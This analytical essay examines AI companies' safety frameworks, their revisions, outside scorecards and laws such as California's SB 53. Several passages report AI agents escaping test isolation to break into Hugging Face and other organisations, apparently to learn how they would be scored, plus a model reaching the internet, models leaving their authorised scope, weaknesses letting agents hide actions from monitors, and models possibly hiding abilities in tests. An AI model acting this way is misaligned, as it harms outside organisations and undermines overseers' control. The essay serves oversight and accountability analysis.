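Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before it had to meet the standard that same month. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that on 14 May the company widened the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's filters than from an employee stealing the model.

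Anthropic also dropped a related promise. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 post, committed the company to writing its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025, Anthropic gave up a general commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It activated ASL-3 two months later, and ASL-4 was still largely undefined in February 2026.

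OpenAI took a similar precaution in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The company treated the model as High anyway and activated "the associated safeguards", though whether it activated all of them is in dispute.

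### Disputed and broken promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with this release, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported. Since January, a California law known as SB 53 had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework contains extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The two sides disagree about when OpenAI has to use them:

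- Midas Project: High cybersecurity risk → extra safeguards
- OpenAI: High cybersecurity risk *and* long-range autonomy → extra safeguards

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, in tests. It said that internal experts agreed and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

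OpenAI's reading leaves a problem of evidence, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI assumed the worst when it was unsure about cybersecurity, yet it handled its uncertainty about autonomy by accepting imperfect tests that allowed the release. These decisions could be consistent if the autonomy results were clearly negative and the cybersecurity results were borderline.

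California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is more accurate to call this commitment disputed than broken. The case still shows how much a company gains from loose wording. OpenAI explained what its promise meant in a document published alongside the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand.

xAI's conduct with Grok 4 was worse, but it is harder to say which promise it broke. The company released the model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public, and xAI published a card in August. xAI had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which call for openness about how companies carry out their safety policies, but they don't require a model card on the day of release. xAI fell well short of its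 competitors' usual practice and arguably of the commitments' purpose, without clearly breaching a specific sentence.

Counting broken promises would favour companies that promise little. OpenAI, for example, could face a legal complaint about its extra safeguards only because it had written a rule about them.

Meta has a whistleblowing policy that its other conduct may have made useless. The Future of Life Institute found the policy's quality reasonable, but judged that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company. An employee deciding whether to report a problem will probably care more about how Meta treated someone who criticised it than about the policy. Enforcing the agreement needn't breach the policy, because a company can follow its policy on every report made through its official channel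 while it pursues a former employee for speaking in public.

In its framework, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to keep any such terms secret. This promise is easier to check, because one leaked contract could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important revision so far took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.2. Under version 2.2, Anthropic made a general promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations, and only for "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress,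 at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards a model needs | Use equivalent interim measures, or restrict deployment and further training | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | No special rule | Delay until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | No special rule | Delay until it matches them |
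| A competitor is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay, but must explain any reliance on the comparison in a risk report |

Anthropic's new delay commitments will rarely apply if several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, because Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor competitors it had to match. Even when a commitment might apply, Anthropic would need evidence about its competitors' unreleased models to tell whether it does, and it acknowledges that it will often lack this information.

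The old policy was also weaker than it looked. Its firmest sentence was "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", and Anthropic had already implemented that standard. Only the general promise covered anything more dangerous, and a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was racing ahead without equivalent ones.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. Finally, it believed that it couldn't meet some of the higher requirements alone, citing as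 an example a study by the research institute RAND, which concluded that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

These reasons suggest that the old promise was close to applying. Anthropic wrote that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds and that it was making the change before it reached the higher levels. Version 2.2 required the company to show that a model was well below the threshold. If its tests could no longer settle the question, it might soon have had to provide safeguards that it didn't think it could build. The timing of the change is a bad sign, because the promise might soon have forced the company to act.

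Anthropic's published reasons and its new duties count in its favour. Version 3.0 requires a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because a company without a pledge to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the update closely, in particular because they thought the risk reports and safety goals would add transparency and help make up for the lost pledge. They also preferred an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. They were less worried than others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they had already thought Anthropic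 was unlikely to pause.

Williams and Freund also describe a bad incentive in the old policy. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work, a company has a strong reason not to declare it. A promise to publish a risk report is easier to keep, so it may produce more candid reports. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

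Part of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of that piece wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the change a broken promise. Going by the policy's text alone, "rewritten" is more accurate than "broken", but people who relied on what employees told them have a reasonable complaint.

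Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even when the delay commitments didn't apply. By July the wording had become "would strongly consider pausing", which commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. Another April revision strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

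The July version also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI tools double the speed of research but other problems would have halved it without them, overall progress stays the same, and the model has not crossed the revised threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at a steady rate, without the rapid acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. This is defensible, but it means a model could do a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

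In the same update, Anthropic narrowed its guarantee of access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change is probably more important than its place in the change log suggests, because employees can spot breaches that outsiders can't.

### Weaker wording at other companies

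The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some made the pledge depend on competitors. Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. Someone less worried might judge the changes less harshly, but readers can check the changes themselves by comparing the old and new texts.

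Stelling and colleagues made that comparison for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both updated their frameworks during SaferAI's study.

| Company | Subject | Earlier framework | Later framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | No commitment; "may" share unredacted documents with vetted testers |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Would do so immediately | "may notify" |
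| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Gave an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Revising its case that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

xAI made its changes between February and August 2025, so it had weakened its commitment to outside testing by the month in which it published Grok 4's overdue model card.

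Google DeepMind also began to allow itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues point out that such comparisons can lower standards across an industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the next can do the same and truthfully claim to add little risk. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adopting its reports.

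Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic explained its changes at length. They also caution that a company can simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. A framework can also weaken in one respect and improve in another. Google DeepMind's revised framework also covers manipulation, models with unintended goals and the company's internal use of models, and the Future of Life Institute credited it for this.

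Scorecards that grade documents are well suited to detecting these edits. SaferAI lowered the companies' scores on several criteria when it graded the new versions. But a rater can only detect an edit by comparing versions, because someone who read only the latest one would not know that Google DeepMind had once given a number.

### Models that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

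The incident led OpenAI to review its models' activity more widely. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure doesn't indicate how serious each incident was.

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

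These are the closest examples so far of companies keeping their commitments without getting the intended result. A safety framework depends on testing models for dangerous abilities, and both companies were running such tests. The tests were supposed to protect outsiders, but some harmed them. This classification is uncertain, however. If a company had also promised to isolate its tests properly, it broke that promise, and the case would be policy–practice decoupling.

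Compliance checks could easily miss such a failure. Anthropic has committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it follows its policy, but versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the policy both limit this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass the review in a year when its models broke into four organisations.

OpenAI's response to the first incident did not prevent another. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, described work to secure the company's research environments and monitor its models more closely. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident.

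### Why incident counts favour quiet companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. It would be easy to conclude that high scores are worthless, or even that high-scoring companies are more dangerous. But the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on much more than safety:

Reported incidents = risky runs × escape rate × share detected × share disclosed

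In this invented example, two companies have the same number of incidents but very different public records. A "risky run" is any test or task in which a model could escape, and the escape rate is the share of those runs in which it does.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky runs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Escape rate | 1% | 5% |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
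| Reported incidents | 8 | 1 |

Company A looks eight times worse, although Company B's models are five times as likely to escape in any one run.

Detection probably matters this much, because OpenAI notified most of those 100 or more organisations only after it had started a broad search of its own records. A company that never searched would have nothing to report. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. These findings make OpenAI look worse than a company that let no outsiders review its systems.

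Disclosure doesn't depend entirely on the developer, because victims can also report attacks. Hugging Face announced the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But a victim may not be able to tell whose model attacked it. If OpenAI had kept poor records or withheld its finding, the attack might still be unexplained.

The top-ranked companies also have more chances for something to go wrong, because they build some of the most capable models and can run huge numbers of agents. ESG data has the same problem, since large companies publish more and also do more total damage.

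Failures at low-ranked companies may go unseen. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published almost nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities by June. If they run few such tests, their models will rarely escape from one, but the companies will also learn little about what the models can do. Mistral told Axios that its customers choose their own safety controls, so the index penalises companies that release models openly. With openly released models, Mistral might also never hear about a failure on a customer's computers.

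The incidents show that a top rank doesn't mean a company can reliably contain its models, but they can't show whether Anthropic's models are more or less likely to escape than DeepSeek's. To compare the two, the same outside team would have to search both companies' records equally thoroughly and divide each company's incidents by its number of risky runs.

These incidents also couldn't have affected the grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's first breaches happened in April, but the company didn't disclose them until late July, so a reviewer could not have known about them from public sources.

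### Training pauses and a shelved model

Companies have also given up time and probably revenue for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, that the pause had lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

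OpenAI paused again after the September incident, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these and blocked internet access before it restarted. Also in September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

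A developer's conduct can be more cautious than its written commitments require. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had dropped its general pledge to pause in February, and its published delay commitments did not obviously require these measures. Anyone grading only Anthropic's written policy would have marked the company down in February and missed the pause in August.

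These decisions are better evidence of safety-minded conduct than a new policy would be, because a company loses something when it stops training. But safety may not have been the only motive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits, regulators and further embarrassment, and a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product. The pauses were short, and all of them followed an incident or a worrying test result. They show that the companies can react, but they are weaker evidence that either company would stop for months because a threshold in its framework required it.

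Outsiders also can't calculate how often the companies stopped when their policies called for it, because they know of a few stops but not of the cases in which someone inside argued for one and lost. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart training. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It told METR and Redwood Research that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the repairs.

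## Why AI safety scorecards are especially exposed

A rater can easily record that OpenAI announced repairs to its research environments, but will struggle to find out whether they worked. Climate and workplace safety raters have the same problem, though they can often compare announcements with emissions or injury figures. AI raters mostly have no such figures, and several other features of the field make it easier for companies to gain points without becoming safer.

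### Copying the best clauses

A steelmaker's climate policy is a means of cutting emissions, and the emissions are measured too. SaferAI's scorecard grades only an AI company's safety policy document. The scorecard has no outcome items, so an analyst can't rescore it with more weight on results, as BBFAW did for food companies.

Stelling and colleagues calculated how high a company could score by adopting only provisions that other companies have already written. For each criterion *i*, they took the highest mark that any of the twelve companies had earned and applied the usual weights:

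Peer ceiling = Σ wᵢ × (highest mark on criterion *i*)

The result is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria equally, so a gain in any group raises the total by a quarter of that gain. The table shows how much a company at the median in every group would gain.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
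| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 13.75 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 8.25 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 7.75 |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 39% | 5.5 |

Governance accounts for nearly 40% of the gain, and much of what it rewards is easy to write. G42 earned 90% for describing a management committee on AI risk, a criterion on which the median was zero. OpenAI earned 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, and Nvidia earned 75% for a passage on making staff aware of risk. Another company could add all three to its own framework within a month. It would get the same mark whether its new committee blocked dangerous releases or never met. Korean firms gained points in much the same way with their compensation committees.

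A company could also reach 54% honestly, by hiring a risk officer, bringing in auditors and then describing what it had done. The score alone couldn't show which of the two had happened.

Stelling and colleagues instead use the ceiling as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible. They think closing the gap could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk. They also found that 16 of the 65 highest marks came from companies outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write, which would mean that part of the ceiling consists of promises that were easier to make.

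### No record of catastrophes

Steelworks emit carbon every day, and American mines had enough injuries for researchers to detect a 13% fall after the disclosure law. AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent much rarer events, such as a biological attack planned with an AI's help or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Nothing on that scale has happened, so every company has the same record on these events.

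A perfect record is very weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90% chance. If we initially thought a company was equally likely to be either, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that it was careful from 50% to 52%, and a hundred years would raise it only to 71%.

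Airlines and nuclear power companies developed many of their safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies may not be able to do the same. Some harms could be irreversible, and models could become dangerous before adequate safeguards exist. A model might also hide its abilities during tests, whereas a physical hazard such as coal dust is equally explosive whether or not an inspector is present.

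Near misses are the obvious substitute, and at least one count of them now exists. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

This figure is the closest thing so far to an injury record for an AI developer, but a rater could make little use of it. It comes from one side in a lawsuit. Without a definition of "lost control" and the number of tests, it is like an injury count without the hours worked. OpenAI's competitors haven't had to answer the same questions, so they have no comparable figure.

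California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires companies to report incidents, but it defines them narrowly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thought this was a mistake.

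Nobody will be able to rank companies even by the incidents they do report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous totals. American mine inspectors, by contrast, publish each mine's citations. There are good security reasons to keep some details of AI incidents secret, but the state could withhold those details and still publish the number of incidents at each company.

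### What outsiders can test now

Outsiders can already measure how well a model resists misuse by sending it dangerous requests, many of them disguised, and counting how often it gives a harmful answer. This measures an outcome, and it can reveal differences between companies that their documents don't. The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba Cloud with stronger results on safety benchmarks than expected, although the company has no published framework, and told Mistral to improve its weak results.

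A good test result leaves more risk than it may seem to. If none of 1,000 test attacks succeeds, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.3%. At a rate just below that limit, a million similar attacks in a year would still produce nearly 3,000 successes. Real attackers also share methods that work, so their success rate could be much higher than the testers'.

These tests usually examine the product that customers use, which may not be the most dangerous version. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so a perfect result for the public version of ChatGPT would not have ruled out the attack.

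Independent evaluators can also test a model's capabilities, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without help. A high result doesn't count against the company, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them. These tests are mainly useful for checking a company's claim that its model is below a danger threshold.

Capability tests can miss abilities that evaluators don't know how to bring out or that the model hides. They also miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got 0% for plans to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three got no more than 10%. Climate raters don't have this problem because the gases they need to measure are already known.

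Both kinds of test are more like checking a mine's gas detectors than counting its injuries. Finding a broken detector is a clear warning, but the mine may still be unsafe even if they all work.

### Following a framework that may not work

Nobody has measured how much a safety framework reduces the risk of catastrophe, whereas an engineer who fits a filter to a chimney can measure the soot before and after. A company could therefore keep all its promises and still be dangerous, which would be means–ends decoupling.

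A framework reduces the risk only if several things go right:

Share of risk removed = share of dangers covered × chance that tests detect them × chance that safeguards then work

Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that a company's framework covers 60% of the risk, its tests detect 80% of what the framework covers, and its safeguards work 70% of the time. The company would remove 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the risk. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed every procedure, even though about two-thirds of the risk remained.

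The frameworks are weakest in the areas where the science is least developed. The median mark for measures against loss of control was 6%, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically described research they were doing instead of safeguards they had. Companies can copy risk committees and audits from banks and airlines, but the peer ceiling for analysing risk is only 39%, possibly because good methods don't exist yet. So the easiest points to gain are mostly for running an orderly process, which can't make up for a test that doesn't detect the danger.

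Frameworks may still be useful. Filters that block instructions for making weapons probably reduce the risk, as does better protection against model theft. But if a steelmaker's climate plan fails, its emissions figures will eventually show it, whereas an AI company with a useless framework might get no warning before a catastrophe.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

AI developers mostly choose their own danger thresholds, decide whether their models have reached them, and can change them afterwards, as several have done with their pledges to pause. By contrast, mine owners don't write the safety rules that inspectors enforce, and a steelmaker can't change how much carbon it emitted last year by abandoning its emissions target.

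Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing is a bad sign, although a draft isn't a binding promise and xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen.

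Scorecards also go out of date quickly because companies revise their policies. SaferAI's highest score, 34%, is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The company replaced that version in February 2026, so the score does not cover its current policy.

### Few companies, close to their raters

KLD rated about 3,000 companies after it expanded, but SaferAI scored only twelve and the Future of Life Institute nine. Such small samples would make it hard to test whether the scores predict outcomes, even with good outcome data. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to be about 0.58 with twelve companies and about 0.67 with nine. Most of the correlations in the ESG studies were weaker than that.

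With so few companies to rate, a rater can also advise each one. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". SaferAI published a suggestion for improving each of its 780 marks. ESG raters also publish their criteria, and Sustainalytics sends companies draft reports, but the AI safety raters come closer to coaching each company individually.

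Some of the institute's advice would require real changes. It told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, and told xAI to build a substantial safety team. But its first recommendation to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral was to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. A company that followed only the easiest advice would probably gain points.

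Raters have good reason to advise companies, since they want the companies to become safer and a grade alone doesn't show what to fix. But this becomes a problem when the rater later grades the result. SaferAI, for example, discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, which it ranks third with 24%.

G42's lead over the next companies comes from governance, where it scored 38%. Its scores in the other three groups, 17%, 18% and 24%, were close to the medians. If it had scored the median 20% on governance, its total would have been about 20%, level with Google DeepMind and just behind Meta. G42's text also raises the standard against which SaferAI measures everyone else, because it scored 90% for a management risk committee and no other company scored above 25%.

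A company that gets help from a test's designers is likely to do well on it, whether or not the company becomes safer. This doesn't prove favouritism in G42's case. SaferAI may have persuaded G42 to adopt good provisions, and others can check the marks because SaferAI published its reasoning.

### Laws that give the promises force

The best objection to this argument is that safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. A company that copies an ambitious clause into its framework may now be fined for ignoring it, which makes copying riskier and a high score somewhat more informative.

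The table shows the main legal requirements and voluntary pledges as of late November 2026.

| Scheme | What is checked | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether companies publish a framework, follow it, describe it truthfully and report incidents | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports | A new state office called DIGIT | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
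| The EU's AI Act | Frameworks and risk management for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU AI Office | Duties since August 2025, with fines due to become available in August 2026 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar requirements, plus compliance with them | Independent auditors | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with annual audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the access each company grants | Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges from September 2026 |

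SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Its duty to follow a framework applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The embedded evaluators come from pledges, so a company that drops them faces no statutory fine.

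### Whether anyone verifies conduct

SB 53 does cover conduct as well as documents. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and it may not make materially false statements about whether it has done so. The law also protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General. These employees could expose policy–practice decoupling that a rater would not see.

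But the law does not require an outside audit. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals did. According to a California Assembly analysis, one draft would have delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Under the final law, a company only has to describe how it approaches outside assessment.

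The law also lets companies write weak promises. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" a pause, the company can comply without pausing. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies can be fined for breaking their promises, a cautious lawyer might advise them to make fewer precise ones.

A company may have separate documents for different audiences. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, while its Responsible Scaling Policy was still in use. SaferAI graded the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. If Anthropic treats the compliance framework as the legally binding one, the document SaferAI graded may be harder to enforce.

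In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to check them. Ziosi calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to check a company's conduct. The Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and his office said in November that the company hadn't answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and sent the state mostly public material and redacted messages.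 A scorecard's survey, which a company can ignore without consequence, is unlikely to uncover more.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman disputes this account, saying the company had been open about its efforts to fix the problem, had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and was being singled out for something every major lab faces. No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint's caption cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the most serious legal test of an AI developer's conduct so far may depend mainly on laws that are not specific to AI.

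California may tighten its rules, but the changes are only proposals so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new laws that would include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

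Illinois' audits should be better at detecting a company's broken promises. An auditor can ask for proof that the tests took place and the committee met, but a compliance audit can't establish that the tests detect danger.

New York and the EU could come closer to measuring outcomes. New York's new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems itself and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so. Either could check a company's claim that its safeguards work, if its evaluators have access to the right models and the skill to test them. New York will also learn of incidents sooner than California, which normally allows 15 days for reporting. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, or 24 in some cases.

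Embedded evaluators could see the most, including experimental models, internal incidents and decisions to release a product despite objections. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the pledge. They would be a serious check on a company if they could search its records and publish what they found, but would mostly give it something else favourable to report in its framework if they saw only selected tests and needed permission to publish.

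### Higher scores for everyone

Mandatory publication may also make document-based scores less useful for comparing companies. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance. Many of SaferAI's criteria concern the same subjects.

Suppose a law leads every company to write enough to earn at least 25% on 30 of 65 equally weighted criteria. A company that previously scored zero on all 30 would gain about 11.5 points, and could rise from 8% to nearly 20%. A company that already had 25% or more on each would gain nothing. The gap between them would shrink by about 11.5 points even if neither changed its conduct, and the remaining differences would depend more on small judgements by the scorers.

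SB 53 won't raise every company's score in this way, because its requirement to publish a safety framework depends on a developer's revenue and the computing power used to train its models. Smaller developers could stay at the bottom of the rankings, so a scorecard might partly measure which companies the law covers.

Publishing more text is less likely to raise a company's score when judges can discount empty text. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Of the five, only Meta scored higher overall than in the previous edition of the institute's index. The index covers much more than frameworks, so the scores don't show how much credit the new text earned, but they do show that publishing more didn't guarantee a better score.
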